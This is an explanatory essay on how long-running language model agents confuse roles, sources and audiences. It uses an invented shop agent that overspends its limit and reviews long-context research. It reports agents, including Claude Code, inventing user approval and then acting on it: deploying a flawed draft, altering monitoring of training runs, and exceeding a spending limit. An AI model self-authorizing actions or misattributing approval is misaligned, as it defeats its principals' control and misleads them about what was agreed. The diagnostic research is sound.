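# Role and Context Confusion in Long-Running Language Model Agents

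## How an agent keeps track of a conversation, and what it can confuse

A language model agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as an email account or a payment service, over many steps and often with no person watching. Companies now run such agents for days or weeks. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes runs in which software may call the model thousands of times. During these runs, an agent will sometimes mistake itself for someone else, attribute its own words to its user, write to the wrong person, or describe events that never happened. Researchers and engineers have several explanations, all of which start from how an agent keeps track of a conversation. The model keeps no memory between steps, so other software rebuilds the conversation for it each time.

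### One long text

On each call, a model takes in a text, produces a continuation, and retains neither. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, call the model stateless because its output depends only on the current input and what training has already fixed. The appearance of memory comes from the *harness*, the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and delivers its messages. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer's software by default resends the full conversation with every request. A newer option lets Anthropic's servers hold the history between requests, which changes only who stores the text.

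The harness can send only as much as fits in the model's *context window*, which is the text the model can take into account when it produces its next output. For the larger Claude models, the window now holds up to a million tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that everything counts toward this limit, including the messages, tool results, tool descriptions, the reply itself, and the *system prompt*, which holds the operator's standing instructions and comes before the conversation.

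Inside the window, all of this forms a single string. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to running open models, describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Only *role tags* separate one speaker from another, by labelling each passage as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool. Tag formats can differ even between chat models built on the same base model. One such model puts markers around the user's messages and leaves its own unmarked, while another names the speaker at the start of every message. To get a reply, the harness usually ends the string with a marker that opens the model's turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

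Whoever edits the string therefore changes the model's record of the conversation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) discusses this at some length. If someone deletes an exchange, the model produces its next output as if the exchange had never happened. Anthropic lets developers write the model's earlier replies themselves, and plenty of ordinary software does so. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, the application sets the role of each message, not the model. The user role is meant for what end users type, but it can also serve as "a catch-all" for any other data given to the model, so a user tag is weak evidence that a user wrote the text it marks.

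### Three days in a seed shop

Tansy is an invented agent that manages stock for a seed shop while the owner, Ruth, is away. By Wednesday morning, the harness has handled the following.

| When | Role tag | What the text holds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | system | The agent is Tansy, stock clerk of Ruth's seed shop. It may spend up to £200 on an order. Anything above that needs Ruth's approval. |
| Mon 09:02 | user | Ruth wants a price from Holt Growers for 40 kilos of onion sets. She is away until Thursday. |
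| Mon 09:03 | assistant | An email to Holt, through the mail tool, asking for the price. |
| Mon 11:40 | tool | Holt's answer: £260, good until Wednesday night. |
| Mon 11:41 | assistant | A message to Ruth: the price is over the limit, but Tansy would go ahead. |
| Mon 15:20 | user | Mr Petrie, a customer, asks in the shop's chat when onion sets will be back. |
| Mon 15:21 | assistant | An answer to Mr Petrie: probably next week. |
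| Mon 15:30 | user | An automatic message: look over open jobs, and reply with a code word if nothing needs attention. |
| Mon 15:31 | assistant | A line for the agent's notes file, "Onion sets: go ahead with Holt, £260", and then the code word. |
| Tue 23:10 | varies | A summary that replaces everything since Monday morning: "Onion sets out of stock. Holt quoted £260, go-ahead given, offer ends Wednesday. Next: place the order." |
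| Wed 08:00 | user | The automatic message again. |

Ruth never replied. The table leaves out eighty other wake-ups between Monday afternoon and Wednesday morning, on which nothing happened.

The model receives only the text in the right-hand column, run together with a marker between messages. It gets the times only if the harness writes them into the text. The message format that OpenAI describes has fields for the role, the recipient, the content, some settings and the end of a turn, but none for the time or the sender's name. Messages from Ruth and Mr Petrie both carry the user tag, so unless the harness adds their names, the model can tell the shop's owner from a customer only by the wording.

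Holt's email comes in under the tool tag, which correctly identifies the channel but doesn't show who wrote the words. The email may also be removed later, because a harness can clear old tool results to save room. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes clearing the oldest results first and replacing each with a line of placeholder text. After that, the price and the deadline remain only in the agent's own retelling. Something similar can happen to the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. With older Claude models, Anthropic's software strips that reasoning from the history, so Tansy's message to Ruth might remain without the reasoning behind it.

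The automatic message on Monday afternoon is a *scheduled turn*, which wakes an agent at intervals; some harnesses call it a heartbeat. The harness OpenClaw sends one every 30 minutes by default and, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, passes it to the model word for word as a user message. Hermes, a harness from the company Nous Research, also sends its recurring prompt "as a normal user turn", according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*. Messages from a timer therefore carry the same tag as messages from an employer. The wording can still show that a message came from the timer, and OpenClaw's default text also tells the agent not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, which is a sensible precaution against this kind of confusion.

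A separate delivery setting in OpenClaw sends the reply to the owner (the default), to the most recent conversation, or to nobody. If the shop has chosen the most recent conversation, anything Tansy writes in reply to the half-past-three timer, other than the code word, goes to Mr Petrie's chat. OpenClaw adds no section on scheduled turns to the system prompt, so the model's context may not show where the reply will go. OpenAI acknowledges more generally in its own rules that when a developer builds on its models, the assistant cannot determine whether a separate end user exists, or how its messages relate to what that person sees.

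Agents keep notes to preserve information beyond the context window. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes from earlier sessions, whichever limit comes first. The agent framework from the UK's AI Security Institute can warn a model to save what it needs before older text disappears. But notes help only as far as they are complete, and Tansy's note doesn't record who said "Go ahead with Holt." The agent suggested it on Monday, but anyone who reads the line on Wednesday without the earlier context could take it for an order from Ruth.

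*Compaction* replaces older conversation with a shorter summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which the model writes the summary and a developer can choose to keep the last few turns word for word. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. Ruth's silence is such a detail, because nobody writes down that a reply did not come.

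The summary also depends on the prompt used to request it. As of May 2026, the default prompt in Anthropic's *Compaction* opened with "You have written a partial transcript for the initial task above." Taken literally, this means the model wrote everything in the transcript, including Ruth's request and Holt's email. The prompt then calls for the state of the work, the next steps and anything learned, but has no instruction to record who said what. In Tansy's case, the £200 limit survives because it is in the system prompt, which the harness sends separately. If Ruth had set the limit in her Monday message, it would have been lost unless the summary repeated it. A long run goes through this process many times, and Osmani describes goals becoming less accurate as one summary feeds the next.

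### Four kinds of confusion

On Wednesday at 08:01, Tansy orders the onion sets, exceeding its limit by £60. It also writes to Holt, Ruth and the timer, and each message could go wrong in a different way.

*Identity confusion* means that the agent acts or speaks as someone other than the role it was given. For example, Tansy might promise Holt to come round with the van on Friday and sign the email as Ruth. Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending business for a month, is the best-known source of examples. Perrier and Bennett treat an agent's identity as a list of ingredients (a name, a role, a constraint), each of which counts as active only when it is present in a way that can affect the next output. An agent may pass a test on each ingredient in turn and still make a decision while one of them is missing. If p and q mean that two different ingredients are active,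 and ◇ means "at some step in this stretch", then ◇(p ∧ q) implies ◇p ∧ ◇q, but the reverse does not hold. If Tansy gives its name correctly at noon and its spending limit correctly at one, that is little evidence that both will be active when it makes a payment.

*Source confusion* means that the agent credits a statement to the wrong speaker. Tansy's report to Ruth might begin "As you approved on Monday", when only Tansy had said "go ahead". Ye and colleagues mention a known pattern of this sort in Claude, which sometimes treats its own text as a user's command. The error is serious because people give permission through the user role, so an agent that mistakes its own words for the user's can in effect authorize its own actions.

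In *audience confusion*, the agent is wrong about who will receive what it writes. For example, Tansy responds to the timer by writing that Holt would probably take £240 if pressed. The remark is meant for Ruth, but it appears in the shop's chat, where Mr Petrie reads it.

In a *prior-statement error*, the agent contradicts, loses or invents something said or done earlier. Tansy might remind Holt of a delivery date from "my email on Tuesday", though it sent no email that day. Or it might tell Mr Petrie that the shop has stopped selling onion sets, two days after promising them for next week. This kind of error overlaps with source confusion, but as a rough rule, it is source confusion if the agent attributes words in the record to the wrong speaker, and invention if the words appear nowhere in the record.

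All four are mistakes about the conversation and the agent's place in it. If Tansy advises a customer to plant onion sets in July, it has made an ordinary factual error about onions. Deception is harder to distinguish from confusion because both can produce the same sentence. An agent that writes "Ruth approved this" is lying to get the order through if its own reasoning records that she did not, and is confused if it has no such knowledge. Psychologists use the word *confabulation* for a false account given without intent to deceive, usually to fill a gap. The finished message seldom shows whether the agent was lying or confused. A change of tone is much less serious, since Tansy may grow curt by Wednesday or start overusing exclamation marks and still keep track of who it is, who said what and who is reading.

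### Four explanations for one bad order

None of these definitions includes a cause, and the over-limit order could have several. The long-context explanation is that earlier instructions influence the model less as more text follows them, so the £200 limit is still in the context but has little effect. The misattribution explanation is that the model misjudges where text came from, even when the tag is correct, and takes Tansy's "go ahead" for Ruth's. The trained-default explanation is that the model stops following the role in the system prompt and reverts to the *persona*, or character, that training instilled. It then acts as a helpful assistant finishing the task at hand instead of a stock clerk with a budget. The software explanation is that the harness dropped or mislabelled something, and the model correctly read a text that was already wrong.

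How to prevent a repeat depends on the cause. If length is to blame, the shop can repeat the limit just before each purchase or restart Tansy with a shorter text, and any harness can count the tokens in the window as a warning sign. Repeating the limit does little against misattribution, because when Tansy treats text from another source as Ruth's approval, the purchase appears to follow the rule. Misattribution should be fixed in the model's training. A *role probe*, a simple classifier that reads from the model's internal activity which speaker it attributes a passage to, may provide a warning, but a shop that rents its model over the internet has no access to that activity. If the agent slides into its trained default, the developer would have to make the assigned role hold better, and the operator would watch for the agent describing itself or its job in terms that the system prompt never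 used.

A software fault can be fixed without changing the model, by rewriting the summary prompt or adding senders' names to the messages. A person can check for one by comparing the text the model received with a separate log of what happened. One cause can also lead to another. A model writes the summary, so if it misattributes a go-ahead, the harness passes that mistake on as part of the record. With Claude, a person can read the summary, but OpenAI encrypts the equivalent item, so its contents can't be compared with the log.

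## The view that long contexts weaken earlier instructions

According to the long-context view, Tansy could probably still have recited the £200 limit on Wednesday morning, but the limit no longer had much effect on what Tansy did. This explanation has the simplest mechanism of the four, and anyone can check part of it with pen and paper.

### Sharing out a fixed total

Most language models are *transformers*. To produce each new token, a transformer draws on the earlier ones through an operation known as attention. It gives every earlier token a score for its relevance to the next one and then turns the scores into weights. In simplified form, the standard formula is:

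weight of a token = e^score ÷ (the sum of e^score over every token in the context)

The weights add up to 1 however long the text is, so giving weight to a new token leaves less for the others. A large model runs this calculation in hundreds or thousands of *attention heads*, each with its own scores.

Suppose an attention head gives each token of a 1,000-token system prompt 20 times the weight of any other token. If the context contains 10,000 other tokens, the prompt receives 20,000 ÷ 30,000, or about 67%, of the head's attention. If it contains a million other tokens, the prompt receives 20,000 ÷ 1,020,000, or about 2%, even though each prompt token still has 20 times the weight of any other token.

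A trained model can counter this by sharpening its attention as the text grows. Attention weights depend exponentially on scores, so a modest rise in a token's score can increase its weight substantially.

| Other tokens | Prompt's share at 20 times the weight | Weight ratio needed to hold 67% | Score lead that gives this ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 67% | 20 | 3.0 |
| 100,000 | 17% | 200 | 5.3 |
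| 1,000,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 7.6 |

Between the first row and the last, the other text grows by a factor of 100, so the prompt's tokens need a score higher by ln 100, or about 4.6, to keep the same share of attention. Each further tenfold increase requires another 2.3. The formula allows this, but the model has to learn it, and it will only do so if its training tasks depend on earlier passages. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports one attempt at such training. Mistral-7B, a small model, was trained on questions that required either one stretch of about 128 tokens from a text of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, or several such stretches together. Afterwards it missed much less of the information in the middle of its input.

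Sharper attention also has to be directed at the right text. An attention head that responded to anything resembling a spending decision would raise the scores of both the £200 limit and Tansy's own note, "Onion sets: go ahead with Holt, £260".

### Drift within eight rounds

The best-known evidence that models follow instructions less as a conversation goes on comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. For instance, one copy might be told to always reply in French and the other to be very happy. Afterwards, they replaced the partner's message in each round with a fixed probe question, and a short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the question was "What do you do in London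 as a tourist?" and the score was how likely the answer was to be in French. They wrote 100 system prompts and averaged the results over 200 conversations. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less over the eight rounds.

The model also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it had never seen and could only pick up from how the partner talked. This is close to small-scale identity confusion. An agent that spends three days reading a supplier's emails is in a similar position.

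To find the cause, Li and colleagues tracked the share of attention that went to the system prompt. The share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If attention spread evenly, the share would fall smoothly with every token, whoever wrote it. Their geometric explanation, which assumes an idealized model, is that the model's own words stay within the narrow range of internal directions that the prompt set up, while a conversation partner's words widen that range. If this holds for real agents, incoming emails and tool results should weaken a system prompt faster than the agent's own long reasoning does, a difference the simple calculation above does not predict.

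They also tried to increase attention to the system prompt by replacing its share of attention, π, with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 2% becomes 14%. Chatbots using this method followed their instructions more closely but were somewhat less accurate on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt worked better in later rounds but used up a good deal of the context window.

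Extra attention to a prompt should make a model follow it more closely whatever caused the drift, so this effect does not show that falling attention was the cause. Li and colleagues say they have shown only that drift and falling attention occur together. Their attention plot comes from one head of a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. That model's context window held 4,096 tokens, a tiny fraction of a current one. The paper is best read as history and as the source of a measure that later work has built on.

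### Which part of a long text suffers

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Lost in the Middle* that the position of information affected how well the models of the time used it, so the share of attention is not the only factor. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 documents, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it came first or last and worst when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score dropped by more than 20% between the best and worst positions. At its worst, it scored below the 56.1% it got with no documents.

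This result counts against the view that the oldest material suffers most, since the beginning was one of the two best positions. The pattern changed somewhat with longer inputs. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favored the most recent text, and that in long inputs they often recalled a fact from the middle better than one from the very start. By mid-2025, a test of 18 models at 11 positions found that position had no notable effect on how well they found a planted sentence.

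### Longer text, same task

That test is part of Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025). Chroma works on retrieval for AI applications, so it has some stake in the finding that models do badly with long contexts, but the design is careful. Chroma kept the task the same and changed only the amount of text around it. In many other tests, a longer input also makes the task harder, so a falling score could come from either the length or the difficulty.

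In the classic "needle in a haystack" test, a model has to find one planted sentence in a long document. Performance still declined with length, and it declined faster when the question was less similar in meaning to the needle. One needle gave the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. Adding a similar sentence that didn't answer the question, such as one giving the best advice from a college professor, increased errors, and adding four increased them further. Surprisingly, all 18 models did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Since shuffling doesn't change the length, the number of competing tokens can't be the only factor.

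A second experiment is closer to an agent's situation. The models answered 306 questions about past chats with a user, once from the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did markedly better on the short version. When asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, when it did. This is a prior-statement error, but a cautious one, and much of the gap for the Claude models came from similar refusals to commit to an answer. An agent that says it can't find Ruth's approval is much safer than one that reports an approval she never gave.

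Chroma also asked models to copy a long sequence of one repeated word that contained a single different word. In this task the models' own output fills the context, and all of them performed worse as the sequence got longer. At around 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B sometimes stopped copying and output text saying that it was not in the mood and might go to the beach.

In ordinary needle tests, the question usually repeats words from the answer, so a model can find the answer by matching words. NoLiMa (short for "No Literal Matching"), a 2025 benchmark by Modarressi and colleagues, removes this shortcut. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To make the connection, the model must know that the opera house is in Dresden. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle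 Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) lists recent NoLiMa scores for small models. Qwen2.5-7B falls from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B falls from 30.6% to 4.0%. Changing how the model handles positions raises Qwen2.5-7B's scores to 56.5% and 29.1%, but they still decline with length. However, 72.4% of NoLiMa's questions also require outside knowledge, by Chroma's count, and a small model may not know where the opera house is.

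None of these tests shows whether the model failed to find the old text or found it and failed to use it. For Tansy, that is the difference between missing the £200 limit and ignoring it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the two separately. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and put filler between the facts and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question exactly. With 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 out of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without an error, as well as it did on short inputs, but its accuracy at answering them fell by 24.2%. Across models and tasks, the drops ranged from 13.9% to 85%.

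In one example, x₁ is 100, x₂ equals x₁, and the model has to compute x₂ + 46. With 25,000 blank spaces in between, it writes that x₂ equals 100, but three steps later it writes that it cannot answer because it does not have the value of x₂.

Two further experiments bear on whether diluted attention explains the loss. The first put blank space before the facts and kept the facts right next to the question, so the blanks could draw attention away without adding distance. Accuracy dropped by up to 20%. The second masked the filler so that the model could give it no attention, and only the distance between facts and question grew. Llama still lost 50 of its 97 points on a task of adding three numbers from a list. So neither dilution nor distance can be the whole mechanism. Du and colleagues suspect that training leaves models with a bias about positions, in which case the problem would come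 as much from training as from how attention is divided.

The larger commercial models were more robust. With blanks as filler, GPT-4o kept a perfect score on the additions throughout and lost at most 8.5 points on any other task. But the Claude model in the test lost 67.6 points on general knowledge, so a model's size does not reliably predict its robustness. Models did much better when they recited the relevant facts and then solved the problem from the recitation alone. On school arithmetic at 26,250 tokens, this raised Mistral-7B's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. An agent could similarly copy out the spending limit and the record of approvals, then decide on the purchase in a fresh, short context.

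### The same request over several turns

Unlike a long document, a conversation arrives in pieces, with the model's own replies in between. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 instructions into fragments. One was a school problem about how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A simulated user revealed at most one fragment per turn, starting with the general request. In more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model got the full instruction at once.

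Models given the same fragments in one bulleted message reached 95.1% of the original score, so rewording did not cause the drop. The models' best results fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled.

People often cite this result as evidence that long conversations degrade models, but most of the conversations were short. In a follow-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, performance dropped as soon as the instruction was split into two parts. Attention spread over a few hundred extra tokens is a poor explanation for such a large drop. Laban and colleagues found that models guessed at missing details, offered a full answer too early and then relied on that answer when the user's later messages contradicted it.

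Their test of reminders supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o scored 93.0% when it received the full instruction at once and 59.1% when it received the instruction in fragments. Repeating all earlier fragments at every turn raised the score to 65.3%, and restating the complete instruction once at the end raised it to 76.6%. That final restatement puts every requirement in the most recent message, where fading should not be a problem. About half the loss remained, and the main difference from the full-instruction case was the earlier exchange, which included the model's own wrong attempts.

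### How much of the decline remains in late 2026

Models have become much better at plain fact-finding in long contexts, and little of the decline seen in 2023 remains. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports much higher long-context scores than Google's previous open models achieved, with one of the small new models beating the earlier 27-billion-parameter one. The broadest independent test, *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), covered 30 models on inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored about as high as the recall tests allow. The strong open models scored above 90% at 128,000 tokens.

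The same commercial models often did no better than a simple guess, and sometimes did worse, on three tasks that required keeping track of something that changes. In one, the model is given 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, and a long list of swaps, and has to say where the balls are on one table. The other two involve tracking piles of coins and the open orders in a market. Over the whole set of new tasks, scores fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Extra room for reasoning helped only up to about 16,000 tokens.

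These numbers require some caution. A longer list of swaps adds steps to the problem as well as length to the text, a confound that Chroma's design avoided. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to solve the tasks with code, whereas an agent with a computer could write a ten-line program to track the cups. But nobody has written such a program to determine which purchases Ruth has approved and whether she changed her mind, so a real agent often has to keep track of such things from the text.

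*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the eight-round experiment. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day over 28 turns. After every four turns, four models that had not seen the instructions rated the visible symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so little of the assigned character remained by the end. Resending the complete description at intervals slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%. Instructions written by a separate model and tailored to whatever had just slipped slowed it by 87%, but no method stopped it altogether.

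Twenty-eight turns fill only a small part of a modern context window. Claude Sonnet 5, which is in both studies, can find a fact among half a million tokens, so it is unlikely to have lost access to the persona description. A third kind of reminder, two sentences long, told the model to remember the persona in its system prompt without describing that persona. This also slowed the decline, by 22% to 27%, which was possible only if the model could still consult the original description. In these results, the instructions remain available but influence the model less. The experiment does not show whether the growing text or a habit from training causes this.

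### What to expect of an agent

If context length causes agents' confusion, errors should become more frequent as a session fills the window and less frequent after each compaction. An agent on its hundredth wake-up with a nearly empty window should be about as reliable as on its first. But Tansy placed the bad order on Wednesday morning, nine hours after a compaction, when its context was probably among the shortest of the week and an error should have been relatively unlikely.

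On this view, the oldest material should also suffer most. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested something like this by having Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records, one per message, and flag any code that had appeared before. Its error rate rose about sixfold after step 200. For repeats from 5 or 40 steps back, the model did no worse late in the run than early on, so a longer context did not by itself hurt its memory for recent records. Late in the run, it missed old repeats more often than recent ones, but it missed more of those from 150 steps back (25%) than of those from 300 steps back (10%). The model also flagged new codes as repeats 39 times in the second half of the run, compared with once in the first, which would not obviously follow from fading alone.

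The natural remedy is to repeat the instruction, but the effect depends on what is repeated. When Serval put the rules before every record, the model made recognition errors within 25 steps in all eight runs, far sooner than without them. A short reminder of the current state worked well. The model lost count of the records in 15 of 20 runs when irrelevant text preceded each message, but in none when the correct count accompanied that text. A shop that wants Tansy to respect its budget might therefore do better to repeat "limit £200, Ruth has approved nothing above it" than the whole system prompt, provided the harness keeps that line accurate.

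Most of the evidence for the long-context view comes from tests of whether a model can find or use a fact, and very little of it concerns who supplied the fact. In Chroma's near misses, the planted sentence names both the professor and the classmate, so the model can tell them apart without consulting a role tag. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses a stricter version of NoLiMa, with inputs of up to a million characters, in which the model must also cite the sentence that supports its answer. The citation shows where the fact is in the text, but a model could cite "go ahead with Holt" correctly and still mistake it for Ruth's decision. Laban and colleagues come closest to the problem when they discuss why models that reason at length did no better in their conversations. They note that longer replies contain more assumptions, which can lead a model to confuse the user's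 requirements with those from its own earlier turns.

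## The view that agents misjudge where text came from

A coding agent with permission to publish appears to have made the mistake that Laban and colleagues suspected. In *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the five worst typos or errors in a draft article. It found five bad ones, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy" and published the draft with the errors still in it. When Dwyer asked whether it had done that, it answered, "Ha, no that was your message!"

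A second case did less harm. Claude Code had failed to finish a search for cheap flights and asked whether it should run the missing routes again. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, giving thanks, mentioning a good fare from Amsterdam to Johannesburg, and promising to check the Paris route himself.

On the misattribution view, this can happen with nothing missing from the context.

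### Harness or model

Dwyer (2026) at first blamed the harness. *Claude mixes up who said what*, a follow-up published in April, suggested that Claude Code was somehow labelling the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user. That would explain why Claude attributed the messages to the user so confidently, since a user tag in front of "Please deploy" would identify the user as its author.

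The follow-up added two cases. On Reddit, someone reported that Claude had written "Tear down the H100 too", about an expensive AI processor, and then said the order came from the user. Another programmer's Claude asked whether it should commit its progress (record it in the project's history) and then treated its own "yes" as the user's approval. After the article reached the top of the forum Hacker News, readers reported similar mix-ups with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. Dwyer added an update that left the cause open, but noted that the mix-ups seem to happen when a conversation approaches the limit of its context window, which users call the "Dumb Zone".

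In May 2026, a user of the code editor Cursor described a similar incident in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, had offered options A, B and C. A message choosing B then appeared, which the user had not sent, and the agent acted on it. Cursor's staff confirmed faults in both their harness and the model. The harness was wrongly adding messages that told the model to continue an interrupted reply, and the model was repeating labels from the structure of its prompt, which made parts of its output look like a user's messages.

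On the forum LessWrong, Young reported that Claude Code sometimes invented user messages while monitoring training runs in an unattended loop. It put a label for human speech in front of the invented text and then obeyed the text, in some cases changing how it monitored the runs. Someone who replied described a related case, in which Claude had asked whether to commit some work. A notice arrived that a background task had finished, and Claude wrote "Yes, please commit", followed by a new instruction about the project's default settings. When the person objected that they hadn't typed this, Claude agreed and dropped it, unlike Dwyer's Claude.

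In at least four of these cases, the agent had just asked its user a question or offered a choice, and the invented message answered it. One would expect this from a system that has learned from a vast number of conversations what usually follows a question. The agent first writes a reply that should have come from the user, and then treats it as the user's. Only the second error is a misjudgment about where text came from, and fixing one may not fix the other. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code's notices about background tasks to state that no human input has occurred, which should make the agent less likely to mistake such a notice for the user's reply.

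### What the reports leave open

Settling the dispute over "Please deploy" would require the exact text that Claude received when it denied writing those words. If the words came after a user tag, Claude correctly read a faulty record, but if they were in its own turn, it misjudged their source. A screenshot is not enough, because it shows how the interface displays a conversation, which may differ from what the model receives.

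In Claude Code's logs, the user role is an especially poor sign that a person typed something, because Claude Code also gives that role to tool results and to instructions it inserts itself. *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examined 17,305 user-role entries in the saved logs of 88 Claude Code conversations and judged that 86.7% were not plausibly human input.

One known harness fault may have contributed to some of the spring cases, but Dwyer's came two months before it. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic's account of a March 26 change meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user resumed an idle session. A bug cleared the reasoning on every later turn too, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

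The reports also don't include the number of turns without a mix-up, so we can't calculate how often mix-ups happen. Dwyer saw the problem a few times in one day and then not again for months, and suspects that people notice it only when the agent has given itself permission to do something bad. The missing count also makes it hard to tell whether mix-ups are more common near the context limit. Suppose the chance of a mix-up were 1 in 1,000 on every turn, however full the window. A session of 50 turns would then have a 5% chance of at least one mix-up, and a session of 500 turns a 39% chance. People would see the problem mostly in long sessions even though a fuller window didn't make it more likely on any given turn. To show that mix-ups cluster near the limit, someone would have to compare the number per turn early and late in the same sessions.

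### How people work out who said what

People make the same kind of mistake, and psychologists have a well-developed account of it. In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed the theory of *reality monitoring* to explain how people distinguish what they perceived from what they only thought or imagined. In 1993, Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay presented the broader *source monitoring* framework, which also covers how people tell one outside speaker from another.

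Its central claim is that people infer where a memory came from, because the memory has no reliable label of its origin. They rely on what the memory contains, such as sights and sounds, a time and place, feelings, and traces of the thinking that produced it. Memories of real events tend to have more perceptual detail and fewer traces of thinking than memories of one's own thoughts. Suppose Ruth tries to recall whether she told Holt to go ahead or only meant to. If she remembers the sound of his voice as he thanked her, she probably told him. If she mainly remembers weighing the price against her bank balance, she may only have thought about it. She can also check the memory against other things she knows, such as that she had no phone signal that day.

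Expectations about a speaker also affect people's judgments of who said what. In a 1999 experiment by Mather, Johnson and De Leonardis, people who had heard a Republican say "I'm pro-choice" were likely to attribute the statement to the speaker they knew to be a Democrat.

Many of the classic experiments resemble a conversation. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, had students in pairs take turns saying single words, either freely or in response to cues. The students later had to identify where each word came from. The framework predicts that a speaker will find this easier than a listener will, because only the speaker can remember thinking a word up.

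That advantage leads to a bias that Johnson and her colleagues called the "it had to be you" effect. When people recognize something but can't remember its source, they tend to credit it to someone else. Even when they wrongly recognize a word that nobody said in the experiment, they usually attribute it to the other person.

This is quite a sensible guess. If Ruth and Holt each made 100 suggestions, and Ruth recognizes all 200 but clearly remembers coming up with only 80 of her own, that leaves 120 she can't place, of which 100 are Holt's. If she credits all 120 to Holt, she will be right five times out of six, and all 20 of her mistakes will be crediting Holt with her own suggestions.

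The reverse error is unconscious plagiarism. In 1989, Brown and Murphy had groups of four people take turns naming members of a category, such as sports or musical instruments. Each person later tried to list the items they had contributed and then to come up with new ones. In both tasks, somewhat under a tenth of the answers were items another group member had already given. The two biases are compatible because the tasks differ. Someone trying to produce an idea can easily mistake a remembered one for their own, whereas someone shown an item and asked who said it will look for a memory of having said it.

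It is harder to tell where material came from when two sources supply similar material. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Landau and Marsh in which participants alternated between solving word puzzles themselves and copying material from an experimenter. The participants later credited large proportions of the material to the wrong source.

In their own experiment, Zindulka and colleagues asked 184 people to think up short solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then to write a sentence about each idea. People did each step alone for some items and with a chatbot for others. About a week later, they had to say where each idea and each sentence had come from. They did worst on mixed work. Compared with work done entirely alone, the odds of correctly naming the idea's source were 95% lower when the chatbot supplied the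 idea and the person wrote the sentence, and 86% lower when the person supplied the idea and the chatbot wrote the sentence.

A drop in odds sounds larger than the same drop in percentages. If people had got 90% right for work done alone, their accuracy would have fallen to about 31% and 56%. Both are still severe losses, and the participants did not fully realize how much they had lost, overestimating their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. An agent's transcript is mixed work in the same sense, since Ruth asked for the price, Holt set it, and Tansy proposed paying it.

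### Six models and a list of word pairs

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test used on people to see whether language models make the same errors. It tested six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. On each trial, the model received a word followed by either a second word or a blank. It had to copy the second word if there was one and make one up if there wasn't. It then rated how closely the two words were related, labeled the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

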